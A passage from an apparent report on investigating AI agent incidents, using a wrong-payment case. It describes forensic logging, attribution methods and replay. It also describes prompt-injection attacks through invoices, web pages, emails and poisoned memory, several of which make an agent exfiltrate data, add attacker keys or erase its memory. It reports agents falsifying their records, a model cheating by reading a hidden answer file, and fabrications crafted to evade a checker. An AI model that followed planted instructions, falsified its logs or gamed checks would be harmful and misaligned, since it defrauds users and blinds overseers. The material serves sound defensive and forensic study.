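For the payment agent, this method would help against an outsider who broke in on Saturday to disguise what happened on Friday, but not against a suspect who ran the machine from the beginning. That person could have kept a copy of A_0 and could forge the whole series.

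### Finding one entry among a million

A plain chain is also awkward for proving a single fact. To show that one payment is in the log, the firm would have to supply the later entries too, so that the examiner could recompute the chain up to the anchored hash. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) instead uses a Merkle tree, which arranges the hashes in pairs.

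transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates such a tree with four records. The software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and finally hashes the two pair hashes to obtain a single root. A change to any record changes every hash above it, including the root, which is the value to publish.

To prove that record 3 belongs to the tree, the firm supplies record 3, the hash of record 4, and the combined hash of records 1 and 2. The examiner hashes record 3, joins the result to the hash of record 4 and hashes again, then joins that to the combined hash of records 1 and 2 and hashes once more. If the result equals the published root, record 3 was in the log. A log of four records takes two supplied hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Since 2^20 is 1,048,576, a proof for a log of a million entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The examiner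 does not see any other entry, which matters when the log contains other people's emails.

Crosby and Wallach reported that their software could prove an event was in a log of 80 million events with 3 kilobytes of data, where a classic hash chain might need 800 megabytes. They also showed how to prove that a newer root covers every event the older root covered, unchanged and in the same order. Their software could therefore expose an operator who rolled the log back and continued it differently.

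They designed this for an operator who may be dishonest from the start, whereas Schneier and Kelsey assume the machine is trustworthy until someone breaks in. This stronger protection works only if someone requests the proofs, because tampering with a log that nobody examines goes unnoticed. At least one auditor must also be honest, and the auditors must compare the roots they receive, or the operator could give each of them a different version of the log. Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers, applies Merkle trees in this way across the internet. Bindschaedler and colleagues list an equivalent standard for agents as future work.

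### What a valid proof leaves open

Even a perfect proof shows only that the entries have not changed since the software committed to them. An entry may have been false when the software wrote it, as with a spoofed tool call, or an event may never have reached the log. If the agent or an intruder can reach the recorder, they can also feed it false entries, switch it off or use its key. The hash chain still verifies in each case because the interference happens before hashing.

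Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that a rule that reads only a log cannot safely confirm some claims if events may be missing from the log. For example, an agent that may send emails only with a person's approval could have two possible histories. In the first, it sends emails a and b, both approved. In the second, it also sends email c without approval and leaves it out of the log. The log, its signatures, its hashes and any checkpoints held by outsiders are identical in both histories, so the rule must give the same answer in both. But the claim that a person approved every email is true only in the first, so the rule cannot safely confirm it.

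Investigators can refute the claim with one email that the agent demonstrably sent and that has no matching entry in a complete list of approvals. Confirming the claim is harder, because they need records from an independent source that would have shown any violation. The proof assumes that this source accurately records everything that passes through it, which real mail servers may not do.

In a teaching example by Zhao, a signed and chained agent log records three emails with attachments and passes every check. The mail gateway, which another team runs, recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. The verdict on the fourth email stays "undecidable" until another record identifies the sender. In the payment case, the bank's records provide a similar independent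 check on transfers, but they would not reveal whether the agent had changed a memory file without logging the change.

### Where the recorder sits

SHA-256 already makes it infeasible to alter an entry after the fact when someone outside holds the latest hash, so a stronger hash function would add little. Putting the recorder in a better place addresses the remaining problems. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the difference this makes with programming agents.

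In one experiment, a hash chain was added to the record kept by the agent aider, and aider was then modified to falsify that record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain still verified in all 28 runs because aider computed the hashes from the false record. A ledger kept outside aider revealed the falsification in all 28.

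A separate process writes this ledger. It logs every request and reply that passes between the scaffolding and the model, and every program started or file changed on the computer where the agent works. A script then compares the ledger with the agent's own record. Anything found only in the ledger was omitted from the record, and anything found only in the record was invented or altered.

In a more demanding test, Dai and colleagues fixed all the comparison rules in advance, recorded 84 new runs and made one change in each of 66 copies. The comparison found 64 of the changes, and the check for invented material raised no false alarms on the 84 originals. In an earlier test with five record formats, the comparison found 109 of 115 changes, but the results on false alarms are less convincing. With the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand, it flagged 37 of 115 clean records. That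 number fell to one only after they had read the records and added exceptions.

The ledger also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. When a model sends several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent, a widely used programming agent, rejects the reply and requests a single call. It saves neither the rejected reply nor the rejection message. In the 84-run test, this or a similar fault left calls missing from the records of 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs, and those records looked complete. An investigator reading one could wrongly conclude that the model had never tried the missing calls.

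Dai and colleagues then tested their own method by giving a model the comparison rules and asking it to insert fabrications that would pass. None of its 65 attempts with newly written text succeeded, but all 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record did. A one-line fix, which lets each genuine passage count only once, stopped all 50 attempts in the next round.

In another experiment, the output of failing tests was rewritten so that both the model and the record received a false report of success. The false report also appeared in the ledger's copy of the model traffic. The ledger still exposed it in all 11 runs where a test had failed, because it had also logged the test program's exit code on the computer's side. For the payment agent, this means that someone has to record what reached the bank as well as the conversation with the model.

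The ledger belongs to the operator, who could rewrite it. Dai and colleagues therefore retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in the 84-run test and found that they matched the ledger byte for byte. Customers whose provider stores no copies cannot make this comparison. The experiments covered five agents and 14 short programming tasks under one operator, so they provide little evidence about agents that run for days or act through other companies' services. For the same study, a language model reviewed the code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. A model from another vendor agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and gave the remaining framework partial credit.

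### HANSARD: recorders at every exit

HANSARD, a design by Sardianos and colleagues, extends the idea to groups of agents that may belong to different organisations. It accounts for three kinds of adversary. An outside attacker may manipulate the agents through text they read, without touching the recording system. An agent that expects an investigation may write misleading reasons or exert its influence through harmless-looking intermediaries. A recorder may collude with the suspects and omit, reorder or invent entries.

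The design places recorders, called witnesses, at five points that an agent must pass to act: calls to the model, tool calls, messages to other agents, writes to memory, and delegation of tasks. The witnesses are not AI agents. They keep their signing keys in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that other software on the machine cannot read. Each witness chains its entries and continuously publishes Merkle roots.

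The witnesses also number the entries on each channel. If the tool-call channel jumps from 41 to 43, entry 42 is missing, and an alarm can go off as soon as 43 arrives. Sardianos and colleagues say this proves completeness, but only for channels that have a witness. If an agent reaches the bank through a channel without one, there is no gap in the numbering. A corrupt witness could also drop an event before numbering it without leaving a gap, so the numbering protects best against losses that happen after an entry is numbered. Sardianos and colleagues accept that nobody can defeat a colluding recorder within a single organisation. Doing so requires records held by another organisation that contradict the recorder's entries.

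Before the system starts, the operator publishes a sealed list of the channels that have witnesses and the known ones that don't. A court can then tell evidence that nobody ever collected from evidence that has disappeared. The quality of the evidence limits what investigators may conclude:

| Tier | Evidence | Strongest permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible account based on the trace | A hypothesis to investigate |
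| E1 | A sealed record from one witness, with proofs of integrity and completeness | What the record contains, and advice on repairs |
| E2 | E1, plus re-runs that support a cause, with their uncertainty stated | What caused the harm |
| E3 | E2, confirmed by independent witnesses under separate control | Which person or organisation the harm leads back to |

An operator that sealed nothing beforehand can never get past E0. This rule seems too strict for the payment case, where the bank's records would confirm the sum and the account even if the firm had sealed nothing. It makes more sense for disputes about what the agent had read, because there may be no copy of that outside the firm.

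HANSARD also has a measure for attribution laundering, the tactic of spreading a harmful act over interchangeable agents:

ρ = (v(all agents) − sum of v(each agent alone)) / v(all agents)

Here v is the fall in the probability of harm when investigators re-run the incident without the given agents. Suppose either of two agents would have made the payment. Removing one doesn't prevent it but removing both does, so ρ = (1 − 0 − 0)/1 = 1. If the payment needed both agents in sequence, removing either prevents it, so ρ = (1 − 1 − 1)/1 = −1. A value near 1 indicates that the harm came from the combination, but it doesn't indicate bad intent, because spare agents installed for reliability produce the same pattern. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for a related warning signal.

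No one has built and tested this whole design. Sardianos and colleagues call HANSARD "an architecture, not a system", and they have not calibrated ρ or established whether the recording is affordable. The experiments in *Hearsay* give some support to witnesses for model calls and actions on the computer. They did not test witnesses for delegation or messages between agents, and they provide no evidence for the tiers.

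### What tamper-evident recording costs

The cryptography adds little overhead. The *Agent Flight Recorder* took a median of 47.6 microseconds per event with every layer on, against 20.3 for plain logging. The paper's abstract gives the added time as about 48 microseconds, but that is the total time, and the increase is about 27. On 38 events from real SWE-agent runs, the increase was about 14 microseconds. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. Preparing an anchor took about 30 milliseconds but happened only once per 100 events, and Bindschaedler and colleagues would submit the anchors in the background.

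*AuditWeave* (2026), a recording library for AI-assisted work, took 93 times as long to record events as it takes to add them to an unprotected list. It still handled about 44,600 events per second on one processor core. That is roughly 22 microseconds per event, far less than the tens to hundreds of milliseconds a model call typically takes.

Recording everything an operating system does is harder than recording an agent's tool calls, because a busy machine generates far more events. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing tamper-evident systems slow such machines considerably and lose a lot of data under heavy load. If an event is lost before it is hashed, the log is incomplete even if all the remaining entries verify.

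A second record also takes up space. The ledger that Dai and colleagues used in the 84-run test and some later runs needed at least 1.08 times as much storage as the agents' own records. It actually used 2.78 times as much, because two of the agents rewrote their whole record at every step and the ledger kept each version.

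## Tracing an action back to the input behind it

If the record is sound, investigators can work backwards from the harmful action. In the payment case, they would take the account number from the transfer order and find where it first appears in Friday's transcript. If the clerk typed it, the search ends there. If it first appears in the result of a tool call, the call's arguments usually identify the invoice, email or memory file it came from. Account numbers are easy to trace because the agent has to copy them exactly for the payment to go through.

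A value that appears in an outside document but not in the user's request is weak evidence of injected data. The clerk asked the agent to pay the week's approved invoices and named no accounts, so the agent also took the account number for every correct payment that Friday from a document. Investigators therefore have to compare the account number with the supplier list or with earlier payments to the same firm.

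Another sign is a new goal that appears in the agent's reasoning right after it reads an input. For example, the agent might reason about matching sums to orders until it reads the seventh invoice, then about updating a supplier's bank details. Instructions where there should be data are also a sign. An invoice normally contains sums and dates, so a sentence telling the reader to ignore the supplier list is out of place. But genuine invoices contain some instructions too, such as a request to quote the invoice number, so the wording alone may not be conclusive.

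These signs don't always lead to the whole attack. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to download a software release from a website and upload it to a GitHub repository. An instruction on the release page makes the agent register an attacker's access key, fetch the received emails, verify the GitHub account and clear its working memory while it carries on with the upload. Fetching the emails and clearing the memory take no arguments, so no copied value links them to the page. An investigator who notices only the cleared memory still has to find the key, or the attacker may keep access to the repository.

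### Comparing intentions, actions and the user's request

The program AgentTracer reconstructs such chains from an agent's logs, which must contain the user's requests, the agent's reasoning, and the tool calls with their results. An investigator gives it the logs and one anomalous event, such as a deleted file. The program finds the tool call that matches the event and extracts the part of the log between that call and the user request before it.

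A language model then reads the reasoning in that stretch and breaks it into separate decisions. It records each decision as

r = ⟨S, A, T⟩

where S is the material the decision rested on, A is the intended operation, and T is what the operation should produce or change. For the wrong payment, S might be the seventh invoice, A a transfer, and T a payment to the new account. The program matches each decision to a tool call that succeeded and drops intentions that the agent never carried out. What one decision produces is often the material for the next, so the decisions link up into chains even when the tool calls share no values.

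AgentTracer next works out what the user authorised. A request leaves out most of the practical steps, so AgentTracer combines it with a knowledge base covering 11 classes of operation, such as reading, sending and deleting. In an example by Yao and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise a payroll file if the total exceeds 1 million dollars, and to send only the summary to an external auditor. The request fixes the recipient, the content and the condition, and the knowledge base adds that the agent may locate and read the file first. AgentTracer then checks whether the user allowed each operation, and whether it had the right target and met the conditions. It classes a decision as misaligned if the decision fits no step of the authorised task.

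Finally, the program traces the misaligned decisions back from the anomalous event. If the chain starts with outside material, such as a web page or a received email, the program reports a prompt injection and gives its source and the log line where it entered the context window. Otherwise, the program reports no injection, because the agent may have misunderstood the request or made a mistake.

In the payment case, this rule could miss an attack or report one that never happened. When a user tells an agent to pay the bill in a file, AgentTracer lets the file supply the payee and the amount but no new tasks. A hidden instruction to edit the supplier list would therefore probably count as misaligned. Hidden text that only gave a new account number might pass, because an invoice is allowed to supply the account. The agent might also have copied an outdated number from an old email without any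 attack. If the program marked that payment as misaligned, the chain would start with outside material, so the program would report an injection. Investigators still have to read the source to see whether it contains an instruction.

For their main test, Yao and colleagues mixed logs of successful attacks from two sets of attack scenarios, AgentDyn and InjecAgent, into five months of ordinary logs from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The ordinary logs covered 1,800 user requests and 9,000 tool calls. AgentTracer traced 300 attacks from each set. It found the exact log line where the malicious text entered in 93.3 per cent of the AgentDyn attacks and 95 per cent of the InjecAgent attacks. On average, it recovered about 90 per cent of the tool calls in an attack, and about 94 per cent of the calls it reported belonged to the attack.

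The researchers also compared AgentTracer with seven other approaches on 100 attacks. AgentTracer found 94 of the entry points, and the next best method, AgentArmor, found 76. Codex and OpenClaw, given just the logs and the task of tracing the attack, found 70 and 69 but recovered fewer than half of the attack's tool calls. Yao and colleagues rebuilt some methods from published descriptions because the complete code had not been released, so errors in the rebuilt versions may explain some of the gap.

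Most of AgentTracer's advantage seems to come from spelling out what the user authorised. It found 91 per cent of entry points, but only 64 per cent when a language model instead judged each decision directly against the wording of the request. It found 74 per cent when it ignored the agent's reasoning and linked tool calls by their order in time, which suggests what to expect from agents that record no reasoning. OpenClaw often stores only a summary of the reasoning from the model's provider, so results there might fall between those for full reasoning and those for none.

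In these tests, AgentTracer only had to trace events that came from successful attacks, which is a serious gap for investigators who don't yet know whether an attack occurred. In a separate test on 100 logs without any injection, it wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate steps (3.5 per cent) as misaligned. Yao and colleagues excluded from that count another 25 steps in which the agent really had strayed from the request with no attacker involved. They did not run the backward trace on these logs, so nobody knows how often AgentTracer would attribute an agent's own mistake to an injection.

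AgentTracer also assumes that nobody has altered the logs or the user's request. If an insider had added hidden text to the logged copy of an invoice, the program would trace the transfer to that text. AgentTracer relies on the agent's reasoning too, although Yao and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning traces can misrepresent how a model reached its output. Matching a decision to a tool call confirms that the call took place but not the reason for it. HANSARD, a design by Sardianos and colleagues, stores an agent's account of its reasoning but never treats it as evidence of what caused an action.

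### Scoring each part of the context

Attribution methods can work without the agent's reasoning. They remove parts of the context window and measure how the probability of the output changes, so investigators need the model as well as the record. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes text that supports a statement from text that caused the model to write it, and its method is designed to find the cause. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, nothing in the context supports the statement, but the misread sentence should still get a high attribution score.

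The method divides the context C into d sources, usually sentences. A list v of ones and zeros describes each reduced version of the context, with a zero for every source that is missing. The probability that the model would still give its original response R to the query Q is

f(v) = p(R | C reduced according to v, Q)

ContextCite converts this probability to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit, and fits a linear formula to the results:

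log(f(v) / (1 − f(v))) ≈ b + w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + … + w_d v_d

The weight w_i is the score of source i. Suppose investigators want to explain the account number in the wrong payment. They treat the invoice's hidden instruction as source 1 and its visible text as source 2, and they obtain these invented figures:

| Hidden instruction | Visible text | Probability of this account number | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
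| Present | Present | 0.953 | 3 |
| Removed | Present | 0.018 | −4 |
| Present | Removed | 0.881 | 2 |
| Removed | Removed | 0.007 | −5 |

The values b = −5, w_1 = 7 and w_2 = 1 fit all four rows. A score of 7 means the hidden instruction multiplies the odds of this account number by about 1,100, while the visible text multiplies them by only 2.7.

Real contexts have too many sources to test every combination. For a context of 98 sentences, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested 32 random combinations and used a fitting technique that pushes most weights to zero. This works because a response usually depends on only a few sources. In their tests, a planted injection got the highest score more than 95 per cent of the time. If no source scores highly, the output may come from what the model learned in training, possibly from poisoned data.

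Legitimate inputs also score highly, because the score measures how much an input influenced the output, not whether the input was authorized. The agent needed the clerk's request to make any payment and the visible text to fill in the sum, so if investigators score the whole transfer order, both may score as high as the hidden instruction. ContextCite can also score a chosen part of the output, taking everything the model wrote before it as given. Investigators can avoid much of the problem by scoring only the account number, since neither the request nor the sum helps determine it.

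Redundant inputs, which also defeat the but-for test, cause a different problem. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the release date of the second season of the series *Andor*. One text in the context states the date, and another is an injected instruction to output the same date. A method that removes one text at a time gives both a low score.

The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, avoids this. It is the average amount a text raises the probability when added, taken over every possible order of adding the texts. With the two *Andor* texts, whichever is added first raises the probability from about 0 to about 1, and the other adds almost nothing, so each scores about one half. The injection now gets a substantial score, but that score doesn't distinguish it from the genuine text.

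Shapley values take a long time to compute for hundreds of passages. TracLLM scores groups of passages, keeps the highest-scoring groups, splits them in half and repeats until single passages remain. Wang, Zou and colleagues tested it with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on documents that averaged more than 10,000 words and contained the same malicious instruction five times. Between 94 and 98 per cent of the passages it identified were malicious, compared with 17 to 21 per cent for the method that removes one passage at a time. Each trace took between 6 and 11 minutes.

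A much faster method, which shows the model each passage on its own, did about as well in that test. But when an attack needed two malicious texts together, it found only 14 per cent of them, while TracLLM found 95 per cent. TracLLM always returned five passages in these tests, however many were malicious. When the attacker had planted only one instruction, it found 93 per cent of the malicious passages, but about three quarters of the passages it returned were harmless. In the payment case, it would give investigators a short list of passages, and they would still have to work out which were malicious.

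Asking a model to cite its own source takes fewer resources but is easy to sabotage. On one set of questions, 88 per cent of the passages that GPT-4o cited for a false answer were malicious. The share fell to 50 per cent when Wang, Zou and colleagues added a sentence to each malicious text instructing the model not to cite it.

Later methods are meant to save time by using attention weights, internal numbers that govern how much the model draws on each earlier piece of text. *AttnTrace* (2025) uses them to find injected instructions after an attack, and *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses them to estimate what removing a source would do. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had found that averaging the attention weights worked nearly as well as ContextCite for one model and poorly for another, so investigators would need to test such a method on the model they are investigating.

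*AgentSentry* (2026) deals more directly with the high scores of legitimate inputs. It estimates how likely the agent's next tool call is in the original context, then with the user's request replaced, and then with suspicious content removed from the tool results. If the agent still makes the transfer without the clerk's request, but not once the invoice is clean, the transfer probably came from the invoice. These estimates require re-running the agent repeatedly. *AttriGuard* (2026) measures how far a tool call depends on what the agent has read, and requires that the reduced context not be tailored to the suspect call, because an investigator who cut exactly the passages that favoured the transfer could make almost any document look responsible.

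### Labels attached at the time of reading

A firm can make later tracing easier by labelling data as the agent reads it. Security tools for ordinary programs already do this, using a technique called taint tracking. The tools mark data from an untrusted source, pass the mark on whenever the program copies the data or computes with it, and raise an alarm if marked data reach a sensitive operation. In a conventional payment program, the mark on the account field would identify the seventh invoice as its source.

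Marks are harder to pass on when a language model handles the data. Any part of the context window can affect the output, so a cautious system would mark everything the model writes after reading one untrusted email. The marks would then no longer distinguish one action from another. A system can instead search the output for wording from marked input, but this fails when the model paraphrases.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a research agent reads a web page containing an instruction to put a reworded version of a confidential patient note into its report. The report reveals the patient's cancer treatment without quoting the note. In another example, an email disguised as company policy makes an agent forward all later mail to an attacker. The forwarded messages contain none of that email's text, because the email affected only the agent's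 choice of action.

NeuroTaint, which Cai and colleagues built for such cases, examines complete logs after the event. It first looks in the arguments of a sensitive tool call for a unique marker it had attached to the source. If the marker is missing, it looks for shared wording and then for similar meaning. If these checks fail, it replaces the suspect source with neutral text and asks a language model whether the agent would have made the call anyway. The model's answer is a prediction, since NeuroTaint does not rerun the agent.

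The researchers wrote 400 scenarios to test NeuroTaint, half of them with a real flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive action. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. FIDES, an earlier method that mainly checks whether a path from source to action exists, found 108 and raised 106 false alarms. Ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses involved text that had lost some of its meaning through rewriting or storage in memory. Most of its false alarms came from outputs that only shared a topic with the labelled source, or that the model could have written from general knowledge.

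In the comparison by Yao and colleagues, NeuroTaint located only 40 per cent of the entry points, the log lines where attacks began. Finding these is arguably harder than detecting a flow. NeuroTaint's large lead over FIDES comes only from scenarios its own developers wrote. On InjecAgent and ToolEmu, two outside benchmarks that label unsafe actions rather than flows, the two methods scored almost the same.

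In the payment case, labels should work well for tracing the account number, which the model has to copy exactly, but less well for tracing why the agent chose it. Suppose the hidden text in the invoice was an instruction to use the most recent bank details the agent could find, and the agent took a number from a fraudulent email. The label on the number would lead investigators to the email, and they might never look at the invoice.

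Sardianos and colleagues propose that recorders outside the agent attach the labels as text comes in, and that no one can change them afterwards. They note that text marked as untrusted still influences agents, so the labels help the investigator but may not protect the agent. HANSARD uses similarity in wording and contribution scores only to decide which inputs to test more closely. To claim that an input caused the harm, investigators have to remove it and re-run the decision.

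### When the planted text lies in an earlier session

If the agent took the account number from a poisoned memory file, Friday's transcript may contain no hostile document. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) uses the term sleeper memory poisoning for attacks that take effect only in a later session.

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a saved instruction changes a later decision. In one scenario, an expense record lists Northstar Travel as the recipient of a reimbursement. An imported note contains an instruction to use Harbor Clearing in future expense summaries, and the agent saves it as a default rule. When the user asks for a routine summary in a new session, the note is gone, but the agent still names Harbor Clearing.

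The researchers built 288 cases of this kind and ran each three times on four combinations of agent and model. When an agent had saved a rule from outside material, it followed the rule in 59 to 76 per cent of the later sessions, depending on the combination. On average, in about 56 per cent of those sessions the agent followed the rule, completed the user's task and showed no odd behaviour such as loops or contradictions. An investigator who searched only for runs that visibly went wrong would have missed these sessions.

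These rates exclude cases in which the agent never saved the rule. The first task also explicitly asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, which presumably made saving more likely. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil and Sunku (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex with four models and found it hard to make an agent overwrite its own memory files through untrusted outside content. But instructions already in the files could be used to attack both current and future sessions. Investigators should therefore consider that someone with access to the disk may have written the entry without going through the agent.

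To trace a poisoned entry in an agent's memory file, investigators can search older transcripts for the tool call that saved it, then examine what the agent had read before that call. If no transcript contains such a call, a person or another program may have edited the file, or the transcript may no longer exist. Backups of the file can at least narrow down when the entry was added.

AgentTracer examines only the log after the latest user request, but Yao and colleagues propose extending it to cover earlier entries. When the chain ends at a memory file, the program would look for the earlier call that changed the file and build a second chain from there. In an exploratory test on 45 cross-session attacks, the extended version found more than 85 per cent of the entry points. The researchers left this result out of their formal evaluation because the sample was too small and covered too few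 situations.

Labels can also last from one session to the next if the software stores them with the memory. NeuroTaint does this and restores the label when the agent reads the entry again, whereas FIDES loses its labels when the session ends. In the test by Cai and colleagues, NeuroTaint missed two of the 30 flows across sessions or between agents. The firm would have to install such a system before the poisoning. HANSARD would also raise an alert as soon as an agent saves something based on untrusted text without a recorded check, because the agent may trust that memory in later sessions.

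Contribution scores can identify the harmful entry within the later session. Wang, Zou and colleagues gave a healthcare agent 50 stored experiences, three of them malicious, and the five entries TracLLM ranked highest included 98 to 100 per cent of the malicious ones. In the payment case, a similar test could show that a saved account number led to the transfer. But if the older transcripts were gone, the score would not show whether the number came from a stranger's email, an insider or the agent's own misreading.

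## Re-running the decision with the same and with changed inputs

Tracing may lead investigators to one suspicious invoice, but the agent might have paid the wrong account without it. They can test this with replay, which means restoring the situation as it was before the decision and letting the agent decide again many times. They then change one input and repeat the series. The first series shows how often the agent makes the payment in that situation, and the difference between the two series shows how much the changed input matters.

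### What investigators have to restore

A replay needs the same model version, context window text, tools and settings, and the memory files as they were on Friday. Some of these may be unavailable. For example, OpenClaw never stores the assembled context window, and outsiders cannot run an unreleased model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a proposal by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to let independent investigators of serious incidents run every model involved.

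Tools cause the most practical trouble. Investigators can't send 48,000 euros again each time they re-run the decision, so they have to replace the bank with a simulation. The simulation can play back the recorded results as long as the agent makes the same tool calls as before. If the agent makes a new call, such as a search for the supplier's phone number, there is no recorded result, and the simulation has to supply a plausible one.

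*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) avoids this difficulty by using an invented online retailer whose tools always return the same result for the same call. To return to any step of a failed run, the software repeats every earlier action and checks that each tool result matches the recording byte for byte, which would rarely be possible with a real mailbox or bank.

Restoring a saved copy of the files may not be enough either. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. A fixed script, with no AI model, then continued from each state. Runs from restored copies of the same state matched one another in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original continuation in 9 cases when tools failed 5 per cent of the time and in 20 when they failed 20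 per cent of the time. The saved copies had left out the position in the random number sequence that decided which calls failed. Restoring that position removed every difference.

An investigator who compared the re-runs only with one another would have thought this replay was perfect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to its history to report how well an unedited replay matches the original run. The mismatches in their test never changed the final result, and the researchers did not measure whether such mismatches would affect a model's behaviour.

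They also distinguish exact replay, which reproduces a run step by step, from replay that reproduces only the frequencies of different outcomes. When the model runs on a provider's servers, investigators may only be able to reproduce the frequencies.

### Why the same input gives different outputs

A model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the software normally draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable fragment, so repeated runs on the same input should produce identical outputs.

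Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

The same input can produce different answers because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, a computer may calculate (0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 as 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) as 0.1. Servers process requests from several customers together, and the size of this batch changes the order in which the chips add numbers. An answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is, even though no text passes between the customers.

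With software that keeps the order fixed for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the faster of two such versions took 42 seconds for a workload that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, another program for running models.

This makes re-runs repeatable, but it does not make them match Friday's run if Friday's server used ordinary software. Investigators would also need to know how many requests the server was handling at each moment. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds that the number and version of the chips affect the output, and that a small rounding difference early in a model's reasoning can change the reasoning that follows.

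Other differences come from outside the model. The scaffolding may insert today's date, return search results in another order, or load a memory entry that the agent saved on Saturday. A web page may have changed, or the supplier may have replied. These differences can distort a replay more than random sampling does, because a wrong memory file can push every re-run in the same direction, while chance variation averages out over many re-runs.

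### 41 payments in 100, or 1 in 100

In an invented example, investigators re-run the payment decision 100 times with the suspect invoice in the mailbox, and the agent pays the unknown account 41 times. They then replace the invoice with an otherwise identical copy without the hidden text. The agent now pays that account once in 100 runs, after finding its number in an old email. Deleting the invoice would have been a poor test because the agent would have had no bill to pay.

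With 100 runs in each series, the true payment rate could plausibly be 32 to 51 per cent with the hidden text and 0.2 to 5 per cent without it. These ranges are far apart, which is strong evidence that the hidden text makes this agent much more likely to pay the account. The 59 runs that included the hidden text but ended without a payment don't count against this, because an instruction can be dangerous without working every time.

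The evidence about Friday is less direct, because the agent ran only once that day and may have made the same payment without the hidden text. Only 1 run in 100 pays without the hidden text, so at most 1 of the 41 payments would have happened anyway. The hidden text therefore caused at least 40 of the 41, or about 98 per cent. If both true rates lie at the least favourable ends of their ranges, that share falls to about 83 per cent.

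Both figures are valid only if the replay reproduces the original conditions. If an insider changed the agent's settings on Friday and changed them back on Saturday, neither series includes the real cause.

The rate also depends on where the re-run starts. In *Why did my model do that?* (2026), Aditya and Gerson had models play a game of finding a secret number from hints that were often wrong. A model could cheat by reading the file that contained the number. Kimi K2.5, an open model, cheated in 6 of 99 runs. When the researchers kept the first paragraph of reasoning from one cheating run and let the model continue from there, it cheated in 25 of 29 runs.

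If investigators restarted the payment agent just before the transfer, its reasoning about the supplier's new bank details would still be in the context window, so the agent would probably pay even if they had cleaned the invoice. To test whether the invoice caused the transfer, they have to restart from a point before the agent first reads it.

Starting the re-run earlier also matters if the hidden text led the agent to change something else first. If the agent edited the supplier list and then took the account number from it, cleaning the invoice but keeping the edited list would hide most of the invoice's influence. Pakhomov and Nijkamp separate the effect of what the agent sees, with everything else held fixed, from the total effect, which includes changes the agent has already made to the world.

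Investigators can also keep the wording and change only its apparent source. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who presented the same false claims either as a model's own thoughts or as text from a user, a tool or memory. Changing the label raised the rate of explicit corrections by 23 to 93 percentage points. A replay that moves an account number from a memory file into the user's message could therefore change the decision even though the number is the same.

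When investigators test a correction rather than a suspect input, they need a comparison as well. In *ReplayRCA*, a second model reads a failed run, picks one step and proposes a different action. The original agent continues five times from the new action and five times from its own old one. The score is

causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the old action

Without the subtraction, the proposal's score would include successes the agent would have had on any second attempt. Canale and Soulis used 62 failures from which the agents recovered unaided only 3.5 per cent of the time on average. The best of 13 models scored 51.3 percentage points, and five of the failures were not repaired by any model. A good score identifies a point where the run could still have been corrected, but Canale and Soulis acknowledge that this need not be where the error occurred. For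 example, a phone call to the supplier before the transfer would have stopped the wrong payment whether the cause was hidden text or an outdated email.

### When the action is rare

An action that occurs in 41 per cent of runs shows up within a few attempts. If it occurs with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If an action occurs once in 10,000 runs, investigators need about 30,000 re-runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If each re-run cost, say, 20 cents, that would come to 6,000 dollars. They would need many more runs to compare how often the action occurs with and without a document.

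By the same formula, if an action never occurs in n re-runs, investigators can be 95 per cent confident only that its rate is below roughly 3/n. After 100 re-runs without a wrong payment, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. Failing to reproduce the payment is therefore poor evidence that someone falsified the record. Even a one-in-10,000 error will happen about once a week if a firm's agents make 10,000 payments a week.

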